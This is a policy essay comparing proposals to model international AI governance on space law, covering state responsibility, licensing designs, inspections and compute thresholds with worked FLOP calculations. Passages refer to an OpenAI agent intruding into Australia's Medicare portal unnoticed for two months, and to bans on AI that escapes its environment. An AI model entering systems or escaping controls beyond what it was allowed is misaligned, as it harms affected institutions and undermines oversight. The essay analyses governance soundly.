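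James Baker's *International law and advanced AI* (2024), a post for the Institute for Law & AI, takes a similar position on responsibility without referring to space. An AI treaty could require states to control companies through national law or, less commonly in international law, place duties on the companies directly. In either case, Baker expects states would still have the main responsibility for enforcing the rules and remedying breaches. He drew on arms control, export controls and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

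Responsibility for enforcement demands less of a state than Article VI does on the attribution reading, since a state that enforces the rules competently has done what it promised. On authorization, however, one of Baker's options is stricter than space law, because other states or a treaty body might have to approve an advanced system before its developer trains it. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a company needs only its own government's consent. A government that distrusts its rival's regulators would gain more from Baker's rule than from a copy of Article VI, but its own companies would also be subject to the rival's approval.

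### Hackers as satellites

In *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (2025), Samuel White of the National University of Singapore proposed extending Articles VI and VII to cyberspace. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, published the piece as part of its commentary on the law of war. White objects that ransomware gangs and "patriotic" hackers work from countries whose governments tolerate or encourage them and then deny any connection. Under the ordinary rule, a victim state can seldom attribute the hackers' conduct to the government.

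White's main rule, taken from Article VI, is that a state would be internationally responsible for harmful cyber operations launched from its territory, whether by government agencies or private individuals. He treats authorization and continuing supervision as the minimum Article VI requires, and expects his rule to push governments to monitor activity within their borders. He takes from Article VII the principle that liability depends on origin, regardless of fault, but only sketches how it would apply. The Lieber Institute piece refers to "a clearer pathway to reparations" but sets no standard of liability for cyber damage and doesn't specify what kinds of damage would count.

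White's rule differs from Article VI in two ways that matter for drafting AI rules. On the usual reading, Article VI also covers what a state's companies do abroad, while White's rule depends on territory alone. If an American developer ran an agent on servers in Ireland, Ireland would be responsible under White's rule and the United States under Article VI. White also makes states responsible for "harmful" operations, whereas under Article VI the victim must still identify a rule that the conduct broke. Australia had trouble finding such a rule after the Medicare intrusion, so White's version would have helped it, but only if "harmful" had been defined to include copying statistics.

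White's proposal is also inconsistent. He says his rule would remove the need for due diligence, but then says the focus would be on whether the state had authorized or supervised the activity, or "made real efforts to prevent" it. If real efforts excuse the state, the rule still requires due diligence. If they do not, a government would be responsible when a teenager it had never heard of hacked into a foreign bank. The second reading is closer to the space model but much harder for any government to accept.

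White acknowledges several difficulties. The Woomera Manual, a restatement of the law on military activities in space, is more cautious than he is about a state's responsibility for private actors. Absolute liability covers only damage on the ground or to aircraft. Proof can be hard even in space, as he illustrates with the 2009 collision between an American and a Russian satellite. In cyberspace, the victim would have to prove where an operation began, and states deny that too.

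The space rules suit frontier AI developers better than they suit hackers, because a state can license only those who apply and supervise only those it can find. Ransomware gangs do not apply for licenses and are hard to find. Frontier developers are lawful businesses with offices and bank accounts. They also depend on specialized chips, which, as Baker notes, governments can count, track and restrict, and which come from a highly concentrated supply chain. In these respects they resemble launch companies, which also need large, conspicuous equipment. The resemblance weakens once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, since people who modify it may be as hard to find as hackers.

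Tracing an operation to its origin may also be easier with AI developers. Australia learned about the Medicare intrusion because OpenAI reported it. A company that keeps records of what its agents do can tell its government, which can tell others, while a gang is unlikely to do so. This depends on the company noticing, and OpenAI did not notice for almost two months.

*Could Cyber Diplomacy Learn From Outer Space?*, an EU Cyber Direct blog post on why diplomacy over space moved faster, concludes that a binding compromise on cyberspace like the one reached on space in 1967 "remains unlikely". White's rule would be especially hard to get adopted, because some of the governments whose signatures matter most benefit from being able to deny what their hackers do. The incentive to deny responsibility is not quite the same for AI, but a government with leading developers would be accepting liability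 for its most valuable companies, while countries without any would accept almost none.

### AI in space is a different subject

It is hard to find a proposal that rewrites Article VI or the Liability Convention provision by provision for frontier developers, as White did for hackers. One may exist, given how much law journals publish on AI, but there is no prominent draft for governments to react to. Arguments about what such a clause would do are largely about a text that someone would still have to write.

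A good deal of work applies Articles VI and VII to AI aboard spacecraft. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) contains a working group's recommendations for regulating AI in space, and starts from the Outer Space Treaty and the Liability Convention. In the book *The International Responsibility of States for AI-enabled Space Activities*, Wedenig starts from the concern that legal rules built around human behaviour may not work when an AI system makes the decisions. These writers apply space law as it stands. If an AI system steers one satellite into another, the treaties cover the collision because it involves space objects, but it is unclear how to judge fault when no human chose the manoeuvre. The treaties do not cover a language model in a data centre, however dangerous. Wedenig's argument about software developers, in his essay for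 McGill, covers only those who write software for use in space.

This literature would help someone drafting an AI treaty mainly on the question of fault. It is not evidence that space lawyers favour extending Article VI to AI used on Earth.

### One treaty or a framework?

A responsibility clause for AI could go in either of two kinds of treaty. One is a single text containing the prohibitions, licensing rules, inspections and penalties, as in some drafts that would license or ban frontier development. The other is a framework convention, in which states first agree on general obligations and a procedure, then fill in the details through later agreements called protocols. States used this approach to protect the ozone layer. A 1985 convention contained few firm commitments, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted particular chemicals.

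*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, argues for a framework convention on AI. The paper mainly compares this with a series of separate treaties on isolated issues, which would have no procedure for developing the rules further. It argues that a framework convention may be the most workable choice but warns that many earlier ones were ineffective. It therefore recommends a hybrid with a wide scope that includes, from the start, specific obligations and means of carrying them out on the issues where states already agree. Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors at CIGI, a Canadian think tank, also proposed a framework convention in 2024.

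A framework convention would give Khan much of what he wanted, because its members could meet regularly and add protocols. Llerena's scheme for updating the list of regulated models addresses the same problem in more detail. He adapted it from the drug conventions, under which the World Health Organization judges how harmful a substance is and a commission of states votes on how strictly to control it. For AI, an expert body would assess the model and a commission would decide. The new classification would apply provisionally at once and permanently after about 90 days. A complete text could include this procedure too, so the need for revision does not by itself favour a framework convention.

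Villalobos and Maas also criticize many proposals for new AI institutions for relying on light analogies with existing bodies and saying little about how the treaty itself would work. The criticism applies to the space analogy too. A single complete treaty would contain both the responsibility clause and the prohibitions, and a state could not accept one without the other. A government that agreed not to permit certain training runs would be responsible, from the day the treaty bound it, for any developer that carried one out. This is the stronger arrangement, but a reluctant government is more likely to reject it as a whole.

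A clause making states responsible for AI developers could go into a framework convention or into one of its protocols. In the convention, it would bind every member from the start, but developers would have few rules to break until protocols were adopted. States could still begin authorization and continuing supervision at once, because those duties don't require a detailed list of prohibitions. If the clause were in a protocol, a state could join the convention without joining the protocol. The United States joined the 1992 climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set the emission limits. If the United States and China both declined to join an AI protocol, it would make few governments responsible for a frontier developer.

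Space law took something like the first course, although nobody called it a framework convention. The UN General Assembly adopted wording close to Article VI in a non-binding declaration in 1963, the treaty made it binding in 1967, and the Liability Convention added detailed rules on compensation in 1972. Liability took much longer in the treaties on biological diversity. Their framework convention dates from 1992, the protocol on genetically modified organisms from 2000, and the supplementary protocol on liability from 2010. That last protocol deals with the responsibility of operators under national law.

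Under Villalobos and Maas's test, a clause on direct responsibility would probably not qualify for the first text, because states do not agree even on the weaker duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Authorization and supervision might qualify, since governments that already regulate their developers would give up less by promising other states that they will do so. But a clause left for later becomes harder to adopt as the companies grow, and the United States accepted Article VI when it had hardly any private space industry to be responsible for.

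## How would states authorize and supervise developers, and who would check the states?

Governments might accept duties to authorize and continually supervise AI developers before they accept direct responsibility for them. The Outer Space Treaty imposes such duties for space activities, but it leaves the details to each state, and no international body checks whether a state supervises its space companies well. Four proposals for AI specify these details, and they differ in who can refuse a developer permission, who inspects it, and what happens when the developer or its government does not comply.

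### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) draws heavily on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related policies, so a government that wants its airlines to reach the largest markets has to supervise them properly.

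Trager and colleagues propose a new International AI Organization (IAIO) that would write minimum standards with national regulators and certify the states that met them. To be certified, a state would need laws that adopted the standards and enough capacity to enforce them. National regulators would still issue licences, and Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds, for companies that train very large models, for the models themselves, and for large data centres. Much of the enforcement would come through the data-centre licence, whose holders could not provide computing power to unlicensed companies or projects and would have to report customers who were training frontier models.

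Other governments would penalize uncertified states by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include those states' AI, and could also refuse to sell them specialized chips. In a stronger version, each state would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to obtain a certificate. The restrictions would then apply to any state that lost its certificate without a new political decision, unless a government changed its law. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one key market left, others could follow.

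Suppose Ardenia joins, and Quillon, an Ardenian developer, wants to train a new model. Quillon applies to Ardenia's AI regulator for a company licence and must show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past. Before training, it also files a description of the model, the data and the hardware, and either Quillon or an outside evaluator assesses the risks. The regulator grants the licences. Quillon rents chips from a licensed data centre, and the regulator checks that the training run takes place there.

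Six months later, inspectors find that Quillon keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a server where half the staff could copy them. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Quillon's safeguards. The regulator withdraws the licence, the data centre has to cut Quillon off, and Ardenian law determines any fine. The IAIO takes no action against Quillon and may not learn of the failure until it next reviews Ardenia.

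If the regulator finds the same server and lets Quillon carry on, the IAIO would ask at its next review whether Ardenia enforces its rules. Trager and colleagues compare this with the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental anti-money-laundering body that scores states on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws. If Ardenia lost its certificate, Belmora and the other members would close their markets to products made with Ardenian AI. Quillon would lose its foreign customers, but so would an Ardenian maker of medical software that had never broken a rule. Such a broad sanction gives Ardenia a strong reason to comply, but other governments would hesitate to use it over one badly guarded server.

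This design includes prior authorization and continuing supervision, and adds a check on governments that space law lacks. It does not include direct responsibility, because Ardenia would lose trade but owe Belmora nothing for Quillon's conduct. Ardenia might not even have a treaty obligation, because Trager and colleagues would allow the IAIO to be a private non-profit, like the body that manages internet domain names, and rely on states to comply because they want to trade.

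### A network of safety institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended a "conditional" treaty that would make development above a computing threshold depend on audit results. The main auditors would be AI safety institutes, the government bodies that Britain, the United States, Japan and others have created to test advanced models. They would set the threshold and test models during training, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit each developer's information security and its governance, including whether its staff take safety seriously.

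The treaty outline has no licensing step, so Quillon would not apply for a licence. It would come under the rules because its planned training run would cross the threshold. If Quillon did not disclose the run, its cloud provider could reveal it, because the provider must identify its customers and report how much computing they use. Ardenia's institute would approve a schedule of tests and could also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set level.

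The private auditor then finds the badly guarded server. Scholefield and colleagues propose no consequence for failing a security audit, so Quillon does not have to stop training. Ardenia's institute could count the server against Quillon, because malicious use is one of the risks the institute must consider. Two months later, the institute's own tests show that the half-trained model can carry out a complex cyberattack without help. The institute judges the risk unacceptable, and Quillon has to stop training.

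The proposal's abstract gives the network of institutes the authority to pause development. The detailed provisions give it less authority. The institutes determine the risk, but states "should ensure" that development pauses and have ultimate responsibility for enforcement. If Ardenia's government considered Quillon too valuable to stop, the network could not stop it. Ardenia would have failed to do something the treaty specifically required, so Belmora would have a good legal complaint but no agreed sanction to use. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and a share in the benefits of AI are the most promising incentives for states, but their list of provisions includes neither.

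The provisions also do not settle what happens when an institute cannot tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. The institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose such a risk, but the duty to pause begins only when they determine that it does. Often they will be unable to reach either conclusion. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know how to make tests of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that the UK institute does not regard its tests as a way to certify that a system is safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model able to answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help a novice to build a weapon. A treaty would have to state whether a developer may continue while the answer is unclear. If it may, the audits are supervision without prior authorization; otherwise, they amount to a licence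 that the institute can renew or refuse at each stage of training.

### A national regulator

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the London-based campaign group ControlAI, proposes turning the same institutes into independent national regulators that issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for models above a set amount of computing, and would have to submit plans for reducing risk and for shutting a system down. Cloud providers and large data centres would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and know their customers. A third licence would cover companies that build applications on a licensed model, and the regulator would grant it automatically unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

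A company could not lawfully start work without a required licence. The regulator would also enforce bans on dangerous capabilities, covering AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, improves other AI, or can escape its designated environment. These bans would apply even to models too small to need a licence. If a developer broke them, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete the AI systems and pursue criminal charges. A safety board could order any model to be shut down.

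The ban on escaping would probably have covered OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal if the United States had adopted it, but only the American regulator could have acted on it. ControlAI's paper does not provide for anyone to check the regulators, or for a government to answer to another government whose systems an AI agent has entered.

ControlAI's regulator is closer to space practice than the IAIO or the network of institutes in that each state would judge its own companies. Its licensing powers are also more complete than those in Scholefield and colleagues' outline. If a treaty made states directly responsible for their developers and required each state to have a regulator of this kind, the treaty would contain three of the four elements of the space model. Without such a treaty, ControlAI's proposal amounts to strict domestic regulation that a government could repeal at any time.

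### An international agency that can say no

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, believes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would probably kill everyone. The website for its leaders' 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration, but it is the most detailed of the four designs.

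Article I forbids states to develop superintelligence and obliges them to "prohibit and prevent" its development within their jurisdiction. To this end, states must ban the largest training runs, those using more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) in total. For medium-sized runs, the state must report the plan in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), with the training code, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency grants permission. It has 30 days to respond and can extend that period repeatedly, but if it doesn't respond in time, the run is approved. It can monitor the run and order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities. Small runs need no approval.

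Inspection would be international too. States would have to move all but small groups of AI chips into declared facilities, where the agency would monitor their use continuously. It could station inspectors there, install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun declared computations to check the declared results. If the agency could not verify what the chips were doing, the state would have to switch them off.

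The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. An Executive Council of 15 states would approve them by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on it but no veto. The host state would have to open the site within 24 hours, but it could object to particular inspectors. It would face no more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

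If the Council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft also lets any member take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on facilities, even in countries that have not joined. The Council would review each action, but the acting state would not need its approval first. A treaty cannot remove the rights of states outside it, and the UN Charter recognizes self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Few governments would accept that a training run is an armed attack, so strikes on a non-member would be hard to defend legally.

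The duty to "prohibit and prevent" in the MIRI draft is probably weaker than direct responsibility, although the wording sounds similar. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that the duty to prevent genocide, like due diligence, requires effort rather than success. If a court read the MIRI draft the same way, Ardenia would not be in breach if Quillon hid a forbidden training run from competent inspectors. The draft supports this reading because it requires a state that discovers such a run to report and halt it, which implies that some runs will escape notice at first.

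Ardenia could still be bombed, because Protective Actions depend on credible evidence that a state "or other actor" is working towards superintelligence, not on a breach by the state where the work takes place. A careful government can therefore fare worse under the MIRI draft than under Article VI. A deceived Ardenia would at worst have broken a treaty under Article VI, whereas under the draft it might lose a data centre without having breached any obligation.

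### Does any present law require permission?

In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models. Lawmakers in the United States and the EU have since chosen lighter duties, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers the period to June 2026. The main laws require developers to assess and reduce severe risks, commonly through published safety frameworks. The most demanding American bill, California's SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

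| Measure | Is permission needed before training? | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | No | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Expected under the voluntary code, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one |
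| New York RAISE Act | No | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Optional, with the same disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Compulsory |

Reporting requirements give a regulator information, and audits give it more, but neither lets it refuse a developer permission to train a model. Illinois SB 315, which the legislature approved in 2026, requires a developer to have an outside evaluator examine its work, but the developer does not need consent from the evaluator or from Illinois to train a model. California and New York considered compulsory evaluation and dropped it. New York's act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to register, but registration gives officials no authority over training runs.

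The EU comes closest to continuing supervision because it can stop an activity that has already begun. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

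The EU's rules do not amount to authorization. A company whose model crosses the threshold for systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks, but need not wait for an answer. The Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign, excuses developers from outside testing if their model resembles one already considered safe or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the code's work on reducing technical risks, has argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

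China's rules come closer to requiring permission. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, officials can delay a release. But the review concerns public release and focuses heavily on political content, and the rules exempt services not offered to the public in China. A Chinese developer that sold its model only abroad would therefore be exempt, whereas the Outer Space Treaty requires authorization wherever an activity's effects are felt.

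The US federal government has mostly relied on developers' consent. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests unreleased models under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Officials then considered requiring companies to prove such models safe before release, but a June executive order created only a voluntary scheme. An accord the White House signed with six technology companies in September is also voluntary.

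The government then went much further by using export controls. On 12 June 2026 it issued a directive that, according to CSIS, blocked access to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen. Under export-control law, a company normally applies for a licence to send a sensitive product abroad, and an agency may refuse. A government that can block most of the world's population from using a model has some power over its release.

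The directive was a stronger intervention than anything in the laws of California, New York or Illinois, but it was not the prior authorization that space law requires, because no rule had obliged Anthropic to seek permission before it trained either model. The test was the user's citizenship, so an American who wanted to attack a hospital in Belmora would have passed, while the hospital's security staff would have failed. Export controls keep a capability away from foreigners, whereas Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to supervise its companies partly for the benefit of foreigners. The directive does weaken one argument against the space model, that a government has too little control over frontier developers to answer for them.

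### Do regulators have the skill?

ControlAI's licences would require a regulator that can judge a training plan. The American policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central government agency would do this well. He expects that regulators will need advanced AI to supervise advanced AI, and that agencies will be slow to adopt it. This worries him more than recruitment, since he grants that the British and American institutes have, by most accounts, hired able people. He also points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the American controls on AI chips. Those controls often have support from both parties, yet Congress has underfunded the bureau and its computer systems are out of date.

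Ball's more original objection is political: a single agency with power over AI would give every threatened profession one place to lobby. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could all press it to slow the technology down or to require a licensed human to review AI's work. He thinks elected legislatures should settle such conflicts openly. He also argues that companies will share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with an agency that might use it against them.

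Ball therefore proposes that governments authorize and oversee several competing private bodies. A developer could choose to join one, which would verify that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball includes safeguards to stop the bodies from competing for developers by being lenient.

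The scheme fails as a form of authorization because a developer that declines to join may carry on as before. The protection from lawsuits would attract companies with a lot to lose in court, but it would appeal much less to a reckless new company, which may be the one that most needs to be refused authorization.

Ball's doubts about government skill would also apply to a mandatory scheme. A state could require every frontier developer to hold a certificate from one of the private bodies, and Scholefield and colleagues already propose giving private auditors much of the work while public institutes keep the most sensitive tests. The state would still be responsible after delegating. A certifier with the legal power to refuse permission would be exercising public powers, like the railway company with police powers in the International Law Commission's example, so its carelessness in issuing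 a certificate would be attributed to the state.

Funding is the easier problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and an AI regulator could do the same, although an agency that depends on fees from a few companies has another reason to please them. Small states could use the monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose for the IAIO, which would examine companies at a government's request and leave the power to punish them with that government.

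The lobbying objection is strongest against ControlAI's application licence, which covers products that compete with lawyers and doctors. It is weaker against a licence limited to training the few largest models, because a teachers' union gains little from arguing about how a developer protects its weights. Politics can also intrude without a licensing agency. The directive of June 2026 applied to every foreign user at once, including harmless ones, whereas a regulator with a working licensing system could have attached conditions instead.

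### Would a government fail its own champion?

Even a skilled regulator may be too lenient, because governments want their AI companies to win. A state that stops a leading developer may let a rival state's company take the lead. In all four designs, the home state would have to enforce a refusal against its own company.

Aviation shows that even in a well-developed system, a home regulator can be slower than foreign ones to act against its own manufacturer. In March 2019, after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in less than five months, China and then the European Union grounded the aircraft, which they could do without waiting for the US regulator. That regulator had certified the plane, leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and still considered it fit to fly. It grounded the plane two days after China did.

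Trager and colleagues want similar freedom for AI. A state could run its own assessments of other countries alongside the IAIO's, as the United States does in aviation. It could also make trade conditional on inspections of individual companies, though they warn that this would be controversial and might make the IAIO's certificate worth less. But a government can keep a foreign aircraft out of its airspace much more easily than it can keep out a foreign AI agent. Even if Belmora banned Quillon's products, an agent running on Quillon's servers in Ardenia could still break into a Belmoran hospital's computers.

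The IAIO would also find it hardest to judge the states with the most advanced AI industries. Trager and colleagues suggest that its board might reserve seats for these states to encourage them to take part, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's board does for states with advanced nuclear technology. They would then help to govern the body that certifies them. They might withhold technical information, and the IAIO might have to accept some of their recommended standards without an explanation. The threat of lost trade would also be weakest against them. If the United States lost its certificate, the other members would lose access to the companies that design most of the world's advanced AI chips.

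A network of safety institutes does not remove the problem. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so other institutes would have to accept its results. Belmora's institute would learn that Quillon had passed but could not repeat the test.

International inspectors with direct access, as in the MIRI draft, would answer the objection better than either alternative, but they would also see the secrets of the companies they inspected. Trager and colleagues left inspection to national authorities for this reason, noting a belief that some states have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to acquire nuclear technology. The United States and China most need an outside check on their regulators, but they also have the most to lose if an inspector copies a training method.

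Space law instead relies on the consequences for the state. On the attribution reading of Article VI, Ardenia would gain little from auditing Quillon leniently, because any breach of the treaty by Quillon would count as Ardenia's own. None of the four designs contains such a rule. Adding one to the IAIO or the network of institutes would require no access to anyone's secrets, and it would give a home regulator a reason to be strict before anything went wrong. The rule would work best for harm that the victim notices, such as an intrusion into a hospital's computers. It would do little about a forbidden training run that nobody abroad can see, so other governments would still need inspectors or their own intelligence services to detect one.

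## What should bring a developer under the rules: computing power, capability or risk of harm?

Inspectors can look for forbidden training runs only if a treaty defines which runs are forbidden, and the space treaties offer no model for that. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty covers all national activities in outer space, whatever their size or danger, so a small student satellite needs authorization and continuing supervision just as a space station does. States have never agreed on the altitude at which space begins, but nobody disputes that a satellite in orbit is in space.

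The same chips can train a frontier model one month and forecast the weather the next, and a student can train a small model on a laptop. A treaty that covered all of this would require governments to license millions of people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a second version of MIRI's treaty draft, that their definition of AI may be too broad because it might include spellcheckers. An AI treaty therefore needs a threshold, and drafters have considered basing it on computing power, capability or risk of harm. Their choice also determines what one government must prove to show that another has broken the rules.

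### Counting operations

Most drafters have based the threshold on the computing power used in training, measured in total floating-point operations (FLOP). More computing has tended to produce more capable models, inspectors can count chips, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. A number also leaves less room for argument than a word like "dangerous". Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which also used a numerical limit, capping American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

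*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets two limits, a "Danger Threshold" where regulation begins and a "Moratorium Threshold" where a ban begins. MIRI's draft also sets two, plus a separate limit on post-training, meaning further training of an existing model. Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty sets no numerical limit.

| Text | Limit in FLOP | Effect above the limit | Who can change it |
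|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^21 | Developers must show that they follow safeguards | A conference of member states, at least yearly; later an international agency |
| | 10^24 | Ban | The same |
| MIRI, first version (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | 10^22 | Advance report, approval and monitoring | The agency's head, for 30 days; after that a majority of a 15-state council |
| | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | Ban | The same |
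| MIRI, second version (Scher and colleagues) | The same three limits | The same, but American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a monitored run in writing | The agency's head, for 30 days; after that the United States and China must both agree |
| Scholefield and colleagues | None stated | Tests and audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | AI safety institutes |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification and duties to reduce risk | European Commission |
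| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | The US state's legislature |

The treaty drafts are generally much stricter than the laws. In their survey of other proposals, Scholefield and colleagues report that Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^24 operations and the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10^25. Tolga Bilge would reserve training above 10^23 operations for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10^25.

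Miotti's ban covers possessing and using a model above the limit as well as developing one, which would cause problems as soon as it took effect. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. MIRI's draft therefore allows existing models and limits only how much further training they may receive.

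Scholefield and colleagues propose letting the safety institutes set the computing threshold and the method of calculating it. This is technically sensible, but a government would have to accept an obligation before knowing its extent. The method matters too, because researchers disagree about whether to count only the initial training or also post-training and the computing a model uses when it answers questions.

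### One training run, counted

Suppose Quillon, the Ardenian developer, trains a model on 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, which is close to the rating of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they do useful work 40% of the time. The run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds.

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

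At this pace Quillon would cross Miotti's lower limit after about four minutes and MIRI's monitoring limit after 42 minutes. It would reach 10^24, where both drafts' bans begin, on the third day, and the EU's limit on the 29th. It would need 289 days to reach California's limit, so the run would end well short of it.

Belmora, watching from abroad, might learn roughly how many chips Quillon has and how long they ran, but it could hardly observe the 40%. If Quillon claimed that its chips did useful work only 12% of the time, the total would fall to 9.3 × 10^24, just under the EU's limit. To get under 10^24, Quillon would have to claim about 1%, which nobody would believe. Uncertainty about the inputs therefore matters mainly when a run is close to the limit.

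The definition of an operation can matter as much as the number. The H100's rating is for calculations on 16-bit numbers, while Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers and gives no conversion. If two 16-bit operations count as one 32-bit operation, Quillon's total halves. On a literal reading of Miotti's definition, a run done entirely in 16-bit arithmetic would contain no FLOP. MIRI's drafters closed this gap by counting the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw number of operations.

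### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 3.7 × 10^24 three years later. A developer could then match a model that once exceeded California's limit without reaching the EU's lower one. After a little more than four years, it could do so while staying below a ban set at 10^24 FLOP.

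Algorithmic efficiency is often assumed to triple each year, but the rate is uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of six times a year. For models with the best algorithms of their time, its central estimate is nine, with a range of three to 40. The table shows how much difference the rate makes.

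| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after three years for what took 10^26 | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 40 times | 1.6 × 10^21 | 1.2 years |

The highest estimate of efficiency gains deserves little weight. Researchers infer efficiency from the part of a model's improvement that extra computing does not explain, so any error in estimating computing's contribution also distorts the efficiency estimate. Even so, the low and high estimates call for very different treaties. Negotiators could revisit the limits every few years if the rate were twofold, but at a ninefold rate a 10^24 ban would lose most of its purpose before many countries had ratified it.

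Writing the trend into the text, by dividing the computing limit by three every January, would probably fail because progress is uneven. The limit would be too strict in quiet years and far too loose after a breakthrough. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing, to the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. The gains also depend on scale. In small training runs of about 10^16 FLOP, they may amount to only 20 times over a decade, against a published estimate of 22,000 times.

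Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. The yearly conference in Geneva that Miotti proposes could be too slow to adjust thresholds after a similar discovery. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work on compute thresholds Scholefield and colleagues cite, want revisions as often as every couple of months. MIRI's draft would let the agency's head act at once if waiting posed a security risk, so she could respond to another 7.2-fold gain by lowering the ban's threshold from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

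MIRI's two versions differ on what happens after 30 days. Under the first, a majority of the council could keep the new limit, even if the United States or China objected. Under the second, either country could let the old limit return by withholding its consent. The veto makes it easier for both countries to join, but gives the country that made the discovery a way to keep using it.

If the limits were lowered, inspectors would also have to watch ever smaller facilities and, eventually, ordinary computers. Sixteen H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, take about a week to reach MIRI's monitoring limit of 10^22 operations. The drafters chose that limit partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Dividing it by 27, to make up for three years of threefold annual progress, would let the same chips reach it in under seven hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International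 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly reports that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later.

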